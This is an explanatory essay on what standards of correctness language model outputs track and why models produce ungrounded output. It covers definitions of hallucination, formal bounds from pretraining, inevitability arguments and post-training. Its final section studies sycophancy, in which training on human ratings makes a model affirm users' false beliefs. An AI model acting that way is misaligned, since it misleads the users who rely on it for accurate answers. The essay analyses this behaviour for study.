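# What standards of correctness language model outputs track, and why models produce ungrounded output

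## What can it mean for a model's output to be correct, and what is ungrounded output?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting how a passage is likely to continue. Its answers usually read well, but they may be wrong. On 11 November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular models "What does PGGB stand for?" (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5 gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an investment fund, "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", and DeepSeek, a Chinese model, gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers are made up. In genomics, PGGB stands for PanGenome Graph Builder, software that represents the variation among many genomes in a single graph (Garrison, Guarracino and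 colleagues, *Building pangenome graphs*, 2024).

The three answers are wrong in different ways. Two of them fit the four letters, but the fund does not, since no word in its name begins with B. There are at least two tests here: whether an answer fits the spelling, and whether it matches something that somebody has actually named PGGB. An answer can pass one and fail the other. A *standard of correctness* is whatever settles whether an output is right.

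### How a model produces text

A model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in the text so far, computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program then draws one token, appends it and starts again. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product of many small predictions. With $\hat p$ for the model's probabilities, and each word counted as one token, a three-word passage works out as:

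$$\hat p(\text{the cat sat}) = \hat p(\text{the}) \times \hat p(\text{cat} \mid \text{the}) \times \hat p(\text{sat} \mid \text{the cat})$$

*Sampling* means drawing the token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. The temperature, $T$, controls how strongly the draw favours the tokens with the highest scores. A token with score $z$ gets a probability proportional to $e^{z/T}$, so if the two leading tokens have scores 2 and 1, the first is 2.7 times as likely as the second at $T=1$ and 7.4 times as likely at $T=0.5$. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of drawing the top token approaches 1. At ordinary settings, one model can answer the same question differently on two runs. Setting the temperature to zero makes the answer repeatable but not necessarily true, because the most probable token may belong to a false sentence.

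Developers build such a model in two stages. In *pretraining*, they adjust the model's internal numbers so that it assigns high probability to each next token in a very large body of text. They do this by minimising the average of $-\log \hat p$ over that text. With natural logarithms, $-\log \hat p$ is 0.69 for a token to which the model assigned probability 0.5, and 4.6 for one to which it assigned 0.01. This produces a *base model*, which is good at continuing documents but is not yet an assistant. In *post-training*, developers adjust the base model further using worked examples, human ratings or automatic rewards. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the pretrained model as a foundation that developers adapt to many uses, for instance by fine-tuning it on examples or by reinforcement learning (training by reward).

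### Five standards

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the standards of correctness conflict. A model receives the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and is asked where Holmes lives. It answers that Holmes "is a fictional character and has no real address".

The answer is correct by *linguistic convention*, the shared practice of speakers that fixes grammar and the use of words. It is also correct by the standard of *fact*, since there was never any such tenant. It is wrong by the standard of *fidelity to a given source*, because the answer must match the passage, and the passage contains an address. Liu and colleagues expect a researcher in summarisation to call the answer a hallucination and a researcher in general question answering to accept it.

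*Formal validity* is correctness under the rules of a formal system, which a program such as a proof checker can check mechanically. The Holmes answer is not a proof, but one can still ask whether it follows from what the model received. It does not follow from the passage alone, though it does once we add the premises that Holmes is fictional and that fictional characters have no real address. The remaining standard is *human approval*, the verdict of whoever rates the answer, which varies with the rater. A reader filling in a quiz about detective novels would mark the answer down, while an evaluator testing whether the model confuses novels with history would mark it up.

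Liu and colleagues want evaluators to declare their standard in advance. The evaluator specifies a reference world (a document, a database, the real world), the part of it that the model can see, and a conflict policy that determines which source takes precedence when two disagree. Each claim in the output is then judged true, false or unknown, and the output counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false. This resolves disputes like the one over Holmes, but it is less helpful for unsupported claims. In another of their examples, a model gives a population of two million for Freedonia, the fictional country in a Marx Brothers film. That claim is classed as unknown, so it does not count as a hallucination, although nothing supports it. The scheme compares an output with a reference and does not cover how the model produced the output.

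### Tracking a standard and following a rule

How an output was produced matters because it can agree with a standard by accident. A program that prints "Paris" in reply to every question is right about the capital of France, but it would still print "Paris" if the French had moved their capital to Lyon. The program's output doesn't track any standard, because an output *tracks* a standard only when it would have been different if a different output had been correct by that standard.

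The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed the idea in 1981 as a condition on human knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* gives a version in which a person knows P by a method M only if they would not believe P by that method if P were false. Philosophers call this condition *sensitivity* and read it as a claim about the nearest possible situations in which P is false. The clause about method is useful for language models because a model may answer from its training on one occasion and from a web search on another, and perhaps only one of those methods is sensitive to the fact. To apply the condition to models, we replace belief with output, which leaves open whether models believe anything, and we allow any of the five standards to take the place of truth.

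Most epistemologists now reject sensitivity as a requirement on knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* gives the main reason. The requirement seems to imply that George can know he has hands but cannot know that he is not the handless victim of a deceiving demon, since a victim would also believe he was not one. This is an objection to a definition of knowledge, so it does not count against asking what an output depends on.

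In an example from Saul Kripke, Henry drives through a county full of fake barns, all of them green, and happens to look at a real barn, which is red like every real barn there. If the real barn had not been there, he might have seen a fake and still believed he saw a barn, but he would not have believed he saw a red barn. Only his belief that he sees a red barn is therefore sensitive. Tracking has to be judged separately for each statement, and a model may track a fact under one description but not under another. The test needs a further adjustment for mathematics, because 7 + 5 is 12 in every possible situation. For mathematics, the test is to change the problem and check whether the model's answer changes correctly.

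A pocket calculator passes that test, yet many philosophers would hesitate to say that it follows the rules of addition. To *conform* to a rule is to produce what the rule requires; to *follow* it is to produce that because the rule requires it. Conforming comes cheap. As Yamada points out in *Rule Following*, any action conforms to infinitely many rules, since for every condition that happens to be true there is a rule demanding the action under that condition. (Whether past use can settle which rule is in force is a further problem.)

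Philosophers disagree about what following a standard requires beyond tracking it. Some say it requires an intention to conform. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, argues that it requires a social practice in which other people can evaluate, correct and justify a performance. The paper concludes that a machine can match the regularities of arithmetic without following the rule of addition. On either account, evidence that a model tracks a standard is not by itself evidence that it follows that standard.

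### Hallucination and ungrounded output

A *hallucination* is a plausible but false statement presented as fact. An *ungrounded output* is a statement for which the model had no adequate basis, whether or not it is true. The PGGB answers are both hallucinations and ungrounded outputs.

A lucky guess is ungrounded but is not a hallucination. The 2024 *Nature* article *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* describes a model that, given identical instructions, sometimes correctly named KRAS G12C as the target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes incorrectly named KRAS G12D. If the two answers were about equally probable, the random draw determined which one the model gave, so the answer G12C was true but had no adequate basis. The same draw would have produced G12C even if the drug had been made for G12D. If the model instead put 95 per cent of its probability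 on G12C, sampling would still occasionally produce G12D, but the usual answer might be well supported by the training text. Inconsistent answers across runs are therefore evidence, but not proof, that the model lacks an adequate basis.

Philosophers have long denied that a lucky guess is knowledge, though their reasons differ. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) adapts five accounts of knowledge to language models. One account excludes lucky guesses because a guess is not a belief, and another because a guess lacks justification. A test that counts only right answers still gives a lucky guess full credit.

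A hallucination can also be based on a source. A model that summarises a document with a misprinted date may well repeat the wrong date. Training text can also mislead a model. *Language Without Propositions* (2026) cites the myth that humans use ten per cent of their brains, which appears in large bodies of text substantially more often than the correct statement.

It is harder to say how much support makes a basis adequate. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) separates evidence-backed output, which draws on supplied data, retrieved passages, explicit computation or citations, from prior-only output, which comes from the model's learned probabilities alone. In its account, the failure occurs when prior-only output appears to be evidence-backed. Treating all prior-only output as ungrounded would be too strict. A model that gives Paris as the capital of France without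 looking it up is producing prior-only output, but a great many training documents support the answer.

A statement has *evidential grounding* when it is based on evidence or a source that supports it. Ungrounded output lacks this kind of grounding. *Referential grounding* is the link between a word or internal state and the thing in the world it is about, such as the link between "PGGB" and a piece of genomics software. Whether models have referential grounding is a separate dispute.

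Researchers use "hallucination" far less consistently than these definitions suggest. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35 per cent defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they also surveyed, 23 thought hallucination should be separated from expressed uncertainty, but four reported having done so in their own work.

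The confusion over the word "hallucination" is partly historical. It first referred to machine translations unrelated to the source sentence, and summarisation researchers then applied it to anything the source document did not support, true or not. Šekrst (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, still uses a definition of this kind, counting a response as a hallucination if it cannot be fully verified against the source, even if parts of it happen to match the facts. Under the definitions above, such a response is ungrounded output.

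Researchers usually distinguish errors of *faithfulness*, where the output contradicts the prompt or a supplied source, from errors of *factuality*, where it contradicts the world. Liu and colleagues illustrate faithfulness errors with a summary in which a company exceeds analysts' expectations, although it misses them in the source article. Their example of a factuality error is the answer that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse.

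The older terms *intrinsic* and *extrinsic* look similar but make a different distinction. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one is a statement that the source neither supports nor refutes, and it may be true. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that HalluLens, a recent benchmark, instead uses "extrinsic" for responses that the model's expected pretraining knowledge does not support. A reported rate of extrinsic hallucination is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

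In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) argue against the word *hallucination*. In psychiatry, they say, it means a sensory experience without an external stimulus, and language models have no sensory experiences. They prefer *confabulation*, which means producing incorrect details without recognising that they are incorrect or intending to deceive. NIST, the US standards body, adopted the term in 2024 and extended it to cover output that diverges from the prompt or contradicts the model's earlier statements.

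But "confabulation" has since acquired more than one meaning too. The *Nature* article uses it only for wrong answers that vary with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Kim and colleagues use it only for wrong answers that no rephrasing, instruction or sampling setting corrects, and call an error that some retry does correct a *semantic illusion*. A wrong answer about sotorasib is thus a confabulation in the first usage and, if a retry corrects it, a semantic illusion in the second. The newer word is no clearer than the familiar one, so there is little to gain by switching.

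### Abstention and calibration

*Abstention* is declining to answer, for example by producing "I don't know". A model can also give a partial answer. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks how certain trade talks ended. The model has encoded that countries A and B were talking and that A wanted a trade agreement, but nothing about the outcome. A hallucinated answer would say that the parties cut tariffs by 15 per cent. Complete abstention would be truthful but would leave out the information the model has. The model could instead report the talks and say that it has no information about the outcome, which would be truthful and more useful, though less satisfying to read than the hallucinated answer. Disclaiming certainty about every aspect of the talks would be too cautious, because it would misrepresent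 the information the model does have.

Choosing well among such replies requires some estimate of how likely an answer is to be right. A model is *calibrated* when its probabilities match the frequencies, so that about 70 per cent of the answers to which it gives 70 per cent are right. Kalai and colleagues explain the idea with a weather forecaster, following the statistician Philip Dawid. At a minimum, the forecaster's average probability of rain should match the share of days on which it rains. Dawid's stricter standard is that, for every probability $t$, it should rain on about a fraction $t$ of the days on which the forecast was $t$. A forecaster can meet even this standard by knowing only how often it rains. If it rains on 30 per cent of days and she forecasts 30 per cent every morning, she is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

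A calibrated probability also doesn't automatically show up in the text. A model that assigns equal probability to ten expansions of PGGB still prints one of them, and may state it as flatly as it would the capital of France. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3 per cent of wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0 per cent of the time and unhedged ones 40.2 per cent, so a hedge is a real but weak sign that an answer is wrong. The study also included questions that, like a bare "PGGB", left out the context needed to answer them. Only 27 of the models' 471 attempted answers to these questions stated an assumption about what the question referred to or noted that something was missing.

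## What does learning to predict text make a model track?

In pretraining, the only standard that enters the calculation is the training text. The quantity that developers minimise, the average of $-\log \hat p$, is the *cross-entropy loss*. If $p$ is the distribution from which the text comes, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[-\log \hat p(x)\right]$$

where $x$ is a passage and $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}$ is the average over passages from $p$. The loss is lowest when $\hat p = p$, so a model does best by giving each passage the probability with which writers actually produce it. Any departure from $p$ raises the loss, and that includes a departure towards the truth.

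Take again the myth that humans use ten per cent of their brains. Suppose writers repeat it in 70 per cent of passages on the subject and state the truth in the other 30 per cent. A model that assigns a probability of 0.7 to the myth and 0.3 to the truth has an average loss of 0.61 on that choice, compared with 2.11 for a model that assigns 0.05 to the myth and 0.95 to the truth. Training would therefore move the second model towards the first.

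### Grammar, truth and copied errors

Models come to track grammar closely because nearly every sentence in the training text is evidence about it, and a modest number of rules covers those sentences. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, contrasts grammar, which has a short description, with a list of birthdays, which has none because any assignment of dates to people is as possible as any other. Grammar also passes the test for tracking, because if English speakers put adjectives after nouns, the training text would contain phrases like "a house red", and so would the model's output.

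A model depends on facts less directly, through what people wrote. If France had moved its capital to Lyon years ago, writers would have reported it, and a model trained on their work would give Lyon as the capital. But if the human brain worked differently, people might well repeat the same myth about it, so a model that repeats the myth is tracking its popularity rather than how the brain works.

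*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) gives only slight support to the idea that training favours the truth in divided text because true answers agree with one another while mistakes scatter. The study trained small models on text that contained contradictory answers to the same questions. When the wrong answers were random, a model with 86 million parameters (adjustable internal numbers) preferred the correct answer 59.0 per cent of the time, and models with 3.5 to 26 million did no better than chance. When the wrong answers followed a coherent false rule, which resembles a shared misconception more than random error does, the main experiments found no preference for the correct answer at any size.

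*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) had already measured how often models repeat such misconceptions. It contains 817 questions, on subjects including health, law, finance and politics, that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. The best model tested answered 58 per cent of the questions truthfully, compared with 94 per cent for humans. The largest models were generally the least truthful, as we would expect if larger models were better at imitating text that contained the errors. Lin and colleagues suggested that training on an objective other than imitation would improve truthfulness more than making models larger.

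Developers have since made such training standard. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the *Nature* article on the PGGB question, reports that post-training reduces some copied errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The 2021 scores are therefore weak evidence about current assistants, but still good evidence about what imitation alone produces.

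### Errors from error-free text

Copying explains only falsehoods that somebody wrote. In the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues ask what would happen if the training text contained no falsehoods. Some models would then make no errors, such as one that always outputs "I don't know" or one that recites random passages from its training text. A perfect model, with $\hat p = p$, would also make none, but it would need an impossibly large amount of text. Their result therefore has to concern models that fit the text well after a finite amount of training, rather than every model.

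They reach this conclusion by comparing the tasks of producing valid text and recognising it. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be a finite set of plausible texts, divided into valid texts $\mathcal{V}$ and errors $\mathcal{E}$. The source of the training text, $p$, gives errors zero probability. The model's error rate, $\text{err}$, is the total probability that its distribution $\hat p$ gives to $\mathcal{E}$.

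In the recognition task, called *is-it-valid* classification, a classifier must label a text as valid or as an error. Half the time the text comes from $p$, and otherwise it is picked uniformly from the set of errors $\mathcal{E}$. Any language model $\hat p$ can serve as the classifier, because it assigns a probability to every text. A text $x$ is labeled valid if $\hat p(x) > 1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of errors, and an error otherwise. This threshold is the probability each error would have if a model spread all its probability evenly over the errors.

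Theorem 1 connects the two tasks. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the classifier's rate of mistakes, then

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} \;-\; \delta$$

The middle term is small when there are far more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the set of texts above the threshold. Then $\delta = |\hat p(\mathcal{T}) - p(\mathcal{T})|$, the gap between the probability the model gives these texts and their share of real text.

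A small example of the theorem has ten people and statements of the form "A was born on date $d$", with 365 possible dates. There are 10 valid statements and 3,640 errors. Each valid statement makes up a tenth of the source, and the training sample contains eight of them. A calibrated model gives each of the eight a probability of 0.1. It spreads the remaining 0.2 over the 730 possible statements about the other two people, or about 0.0002740 each. This is below the threshold of 1/3,640, about 0.0002747, so the classifier rejects all 730, including two that are true. Each of those two makes up 0.05 of the test mixture, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 0.1. Since $\delta$ is zero here, the theorem implies an error rate of at least 0.197. The actual rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or 0.199.

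The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. Above it, each error that the classifier accepts adds $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ to the classifier's misclassification rate. The model generates that error with probability greater than $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the error adds at least twice as much to $\text{err}$.

Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the valid texts it rejects. If they make up a share $b$ of real text, they add $b/2$ to its mistakes. The total probability the model gives to texts below the threshold must also be within $\delta$ of $b$. Valid texts can account for at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of this, since there are at most $|\mathcal{V}|$ of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The rest is the probability of errors. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

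A model could escape the bound by having a large $\delta$. In the example, a model that put 0.9 of its probability on the eight familiar birthdays, where the calibrated model put 0.8, would have a $\delta$ of 0.1 and would make only half as many errors. Cross-entropy training works against this. Multiply the model's probabilities for the texts in $\mathcal{T}$ by a factor $s$, and rescale everything so that the total is still one. The loss becomes

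$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p_s) = \mathcal{L}(\hat p) + \log\bigl(1 + (s-1)\,\hat p(\mathcal{T})\bigr) - p(\mathcal{T}) \log s$$

At $s=1$ the slope of the loss is $\hat p(\mathcal{T}) - p(\mathcal{T})$, which has the same size as $\delta$. For the overconfident model the slope is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, so a slightly smaller $s$ would lower the loss. Training tends to make that adjustment, which moves probability back to the two unfamiliar people, mostly to false dates for them. The model then predicts text better and produces more falsehoods.

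This argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment and that training comes close to a minimum of the loss. It doesn't show that the model is well calibrated in general, because a model that gave every text the same probability would also have a $\delta$ of zero. However, the preprint reprints some direct evidence for the stronger property from OpenAI, whose measurements showed that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining.

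The error-free models from the start of the argument are also consistent with the theorem. The perfect model has a $\delta$ of zero but makes almost no classification mistakes. The model that always outputs "I don't know" has a $\delta$ close to 1, unless the training text consists largely of such statements.

### Facts that appear once

The theorem doesn't give the expected number of classification mistakes, which depends on the kind of fact. Kalai and Santosh Vempala published a bound for arbitrary facts in 2024, and Theorem 3 of the *Nature* article extends it to prompts and abstentions. In this setting, each question has one correct answer, which is random and independent of the answers to other questions, so the training text doesn't help with questions it doesn't answer. "I don't know" also counts as valid, and the training text may include it.

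The bound depends on the *singleton rate*, $\text{sr}$, which is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training text divided by the number of training examples, $N$. If ten examples contain Einstein's birthday six times and four other people's birthdays once each, the singleton rate is 0.4. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen only once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. A high singleton rate suggests that many more facts are missing from the training text.

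With a probability of at least 99 per cent, any training method satisfies

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{\min_c |\mathcal{E}_c|} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta$$

where $|\mathcal{E}_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. In the proof, Kalai and colleagues use the fact that training cannot depend on answers that are missing from the text. One may therefore imagine drawing those answers at random after training has finished. Whichever dates the classifier accepts for such a person, its expected rate of mistakes on that person is one half. Doubling this, as in Theorem 1, gives the whole probability of meeting an unanswered question, and the singleton rate estimates that probability.

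For birthdays there are 364 wrong dates. Suppose the singleton rate is 0.20 and there are $10^8$ training examples. The second term is then 2/364, or 0.0055, and the third is 0.0146, so the bound is 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − $\delta$, or about 0.18 − $\delta$. A well-calibrated model would give false birthdays at least about 18 per cent of the time if each question came up as often as it does in the training text.

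With only $10^4$ examples, the third term alone is about 0.90, so the bound is negative and uninformative. Even with a $\delta$ of zero, it becomes positive only at about 330,000 examples. For country capitals, which models rarely get wrong, the bound is also uninformative, because the singleton rate is close to zero.

A companion result to the theorem shows that, in the example with $10^8$ birthdays, some calibrated model has an error rate of at most about 0.201. This model memorises every answer in the training text. For a person whose birthday is missing from that text, it abstains as often as the source does for that question, and otherwise picks a date at random.

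This construction shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem. A text predictor learns how often writers abstain on a question. Writers abstain when they themselves lack the answer, which may have little to do with whether the answer was in the model's training text. The model's abstentions can therefore track the writers' ignorance without tracking gaps in its own training. (Whether a model has internal signals of those gaps is a separate question.)

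### Errors from a poor model

Models get some questions wrong even when the answer follows a simple rule. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues asked several models how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, which has one. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and other models gave answers as high as 7. The question contains all the facts needed, but the models get it wrong because they receive the word as tokens, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly.

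The theory covers such cases by considering the best classifier that a given type of model can provide. If even that classifier makes many mistakes, Theorem 1 implies that models of that type will generate many errors unless they are badly calibrated. The *trigram* models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two, are a clear example. Suppose such a model must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" or "his mind". It uses only the words "out of" in both cases, so it makes the same prediction. If the two sentences are equally common, the model is wrong at least half the time, however much text it learns from.

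Invented references are harder to explain by the singleton rate. When asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different wrong title and the wrong year. Authors publicise their work, so a publication usually appears in several places, such as a CV, a web page and other people's bibliographies. Kalai and colleagues accept that references should therefore have a low singleton rate, even though they have been a prominent source of hallucinations. This doesn't contradict Theorem 3, which gives only a minimum error rate.

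They suggest that references are a case of a poor model, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. That is plausible, but much less specific than the account of letter counting, where one can point to the tokens and to a method that fixes the problem. For references, the theory classifies the failure but does not identify what in the network causes it.

### Experiments with controlled training text

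The singleton bound is difficult to test on a commercial model because outsiders rarely have its training text. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, therefore built their own training text from film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They varied how often each record appeared, then trained *bigram* models, which predict each item from the one before. As the share of facts seen exactly once rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50 per cent.

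The theory would put the last figure close to 100 per cent for a perfectly calibrated model. The measured figure can differ because these models were not calibrated, and their miscalibration grew with the share of one-off facts. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the relationship better than its exact size. Miao and Kearns found that the size varied with the type of model and the data, and chose not to treat the bound as an equation.

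They next fine-tuned four small neural language models on 10,000 invented biographies. Hallucination again fell when fewer biographies appeared only once. They then made the models overconfident on purpose. In one test, they did this to T5-Small by repeating 5 per cent of the training examples ten times in the last stage of training. Hallucination fell by roughly 40 per cent, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. This matches the example of the ten people, in which moving probability to familiar birthdays halved the error rate.

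The method is less convincing as a remedy. On two GPT-2 models, repetition at the end of training increased hallucination, while repetition at the start reduced it by 8 to 10 per cent. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often, and that repetition could interfere with how it learns rules such as those of arithmetic.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, argue that giving up calibration lets a model avoid hallucination altogether only if the model also stops producing anything new. They define *innovation* as giving some probability to statements outside the training data. When all the training data are true, a model that hallucinates must innovate, because every false statement lies outside the data. They prove that the converse, that a model that innovates also hallucinates, holds with a probability of at least $1 - K/|U|$, where $K$ is the largest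 possible number of facts and $|U|$ is the number of statements not in the data. With at most a thousand facts and a million unseen statements, the probability is at least 99.9 per cent.

The proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic. A model that has learned to add can produce "17 + 38 = 55" without having seen it, and that statement is far more likely to be true than "17 + 38 = 56". Das and Srivastava also prove a version in which some unseen statements are more likely than others, but the guarantee weakens as the differences grow. Their framework also defines a fact as whatever can occur in the source, so a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true.

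Their main experiment has a similar limitation. They trained simple models on 2,350 customer reviews, using between two and seven words at a time, and counted how often the output was new. A human judge and four language models decided whether each output could be a review. The share that failed closely followed the share that was new. But a text can pass as a review even if the restaurant it describes never existed. The judges were applying a standard closer to linguistic convention than to fact, so the result is weak evidence about factual errors.

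### Is hallucination inevitable?

The results so far concern models that fit their training text. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make the stronger claim that no language model of any kind can be free of hallucination. They use *diagonalisation*, the method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

Suppose we list all the models in a given class, at every stage of their training, as $h_0, h_1, h_2, \ldots$ and all possible questions as $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$. We can define a "truth" $f$ whose answer to each question $s_i$ differs from model $h_i$'s answer, so every model is wrong about at least one question. If we instead make the true answer to $s_i$ differ from the answers of all the models up to and including $h_i$, every model makes infinitely many errors, because $h_k$ is wrong about $s_k$ and every later question.

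The proof is valid, but it defines the correct answers from the models' own answers. Nothing suggests that facts about capital cities or drug targets depend on models' answers in this way. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) also gives an argument that uses a real question, whether a given computer program will ever stop running. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case. Suppose a model always answered yes or no and was wrong in only finitely many cases. A table could store the corrections, and the model and table together would answer correctly in every case, which Turing proved impossible. A model that always answers yes or no must therefore be wrong in infinitely many cases.

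A model can fail on infinitely many inputs and still fail very rarely. If it is wrong about every question longer than a million words, for example, its users may never encounter one of these failures. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove that, given some knowledge of how long inputs tend to be, enough good training data can bring the probability of hallucination arbitrarily close to zero. They conclude that diagonalisation cannot explain the errors people actually encounter. This seems right, though their theorem doesn't show that any existing body of text is large enough. Some birthdays appear only once or not at all, which is a reason to think that existing text often isn't large enough.

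A more direct reply is that a model can also abstain. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues describe a program with a database of answers and a calculator. It answers a fixed set of questions, does well-formed sums such as 3 + 8, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. Xu and colleagues reach a different conclusion partly because their definition allows only one correct output for each question, so "I don't know" is normally a mismatch. They concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but add that a model that answers any question outside its training data will be wrong in some possible world. For the calculator, that is a world in which 3 + 8 is not 11, so the result gives no reason to distrust its sums.

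Mohsin and colleagues also count a refusal as a failure, because it shows that the model is incomplete. No model can answer every question correctly, but a model can be incomplete without asserting anything false, so hallucination in the sense defined earlier is not inevitable.

Pretraining does, however, encourage guessing. In the example of the ten people, the ideal assistant would give the eight birthdays in its training text and abstain about the other two. It would make no errors, but it would put 0.2 of its probability on "I don't know", a sentence that never occurs in the source, so its $\delta$ would be 0.2. Cross-entropy training would push it back towards guessing. To get such an assistant, developers have to train it on something other than predicting text, and many of the tests they use to judge the result give no credit for "I don't know".

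## What do human ratings and graded tests teach a model to track?

In post-training, developers can use signals that text prediction lacks, such as people's judgments of which of two answers is better, or grades on the model's answers to test questions. The model then learns to track whatever the signal measures, which may be only loosely related to the truth.

### From ratings to rewards

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. Raters cannot judge every answer a model produces during training, so developers fit a *reward model*, a second model that gives each answer a score, to the comparisons they have. The usual choice is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $y$ and $y'$ with scores $r(x,y)$ and $r(x,y')$, the predicted probability that a rater prefers $y$ is

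$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}$$

If raters prefer one answer to another 73 per cent of the time, the formula fits best when the preferred answer's score is about 1 higher. Facts affect the scores only through the raters' choices, so if most raters prefer a false answer to a true one, the false answer gets the higher score.

Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal as

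$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $\pi$ gives the trained model's probabilities and $\pi_0$ those of the model before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two have moved apart, and $\beta$ sets how hard training pushes for reward. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{\beta r(x,y)}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

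Suppose a user states a false belief, the original model agrees with it 30 per cent of the time, and agreeing answers score 1 higher than corrections. With $\beta = 1$, agreement rises to 54 per cent, and with $\beta = 2$ to 76 per cent. If the original model had agreed only 1 per cent of the time, $\beta = 1$ would raise agreement to 2.7 per cent, so a model that rarely agrees with the false belief to begin with changes little.

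The example also shows that the trained model tracks the raters' approval, and tracks the facts only as far as the raters do. If raters had preferred corrections by the same margin, agreement would have fallen from 30 to 14 per cent. But different facts would not have changed the model's answers if the raters had made the same choices.

### Agreement with the user

*Sycophancy* is the tendency to affirm a user's belief even when it is false. Shapira and colleagues work out when training on human ratings increases sycophancy. For every pair of an agreeing answer and a correcting one, they compute the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, then average the results. If the average is positive, and the Bradley–Terry formula can reproduce the raters' choices exactly, agreeing answers get a higher reward on average, and a little training on that reward makes the model more sycophantic.

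The average depends on the strength of the preferences as well as their number. Suppose raters favour the agreeing answer by 60 to 40 in nine pairs out of ten, but favour the correction by 99 to 1 in the tenth. The log-odds are about 0.41 for each of the nine and −4.6 for the tenth, so the average is slightly negative and the reward favours correction. Strong training can still undo this, because a few agreeing answers with very high scores come to dominate as $\beta$ grows.

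Raters might prefer agreement because it feels supportive or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings encourage more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but did not test this.

They did test how often existing reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken suggestion or challenge, and generated 128 answers to each, half with instructions to endorse the mistake and half with instructions to correct it. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers increased, the selected answers became more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest.

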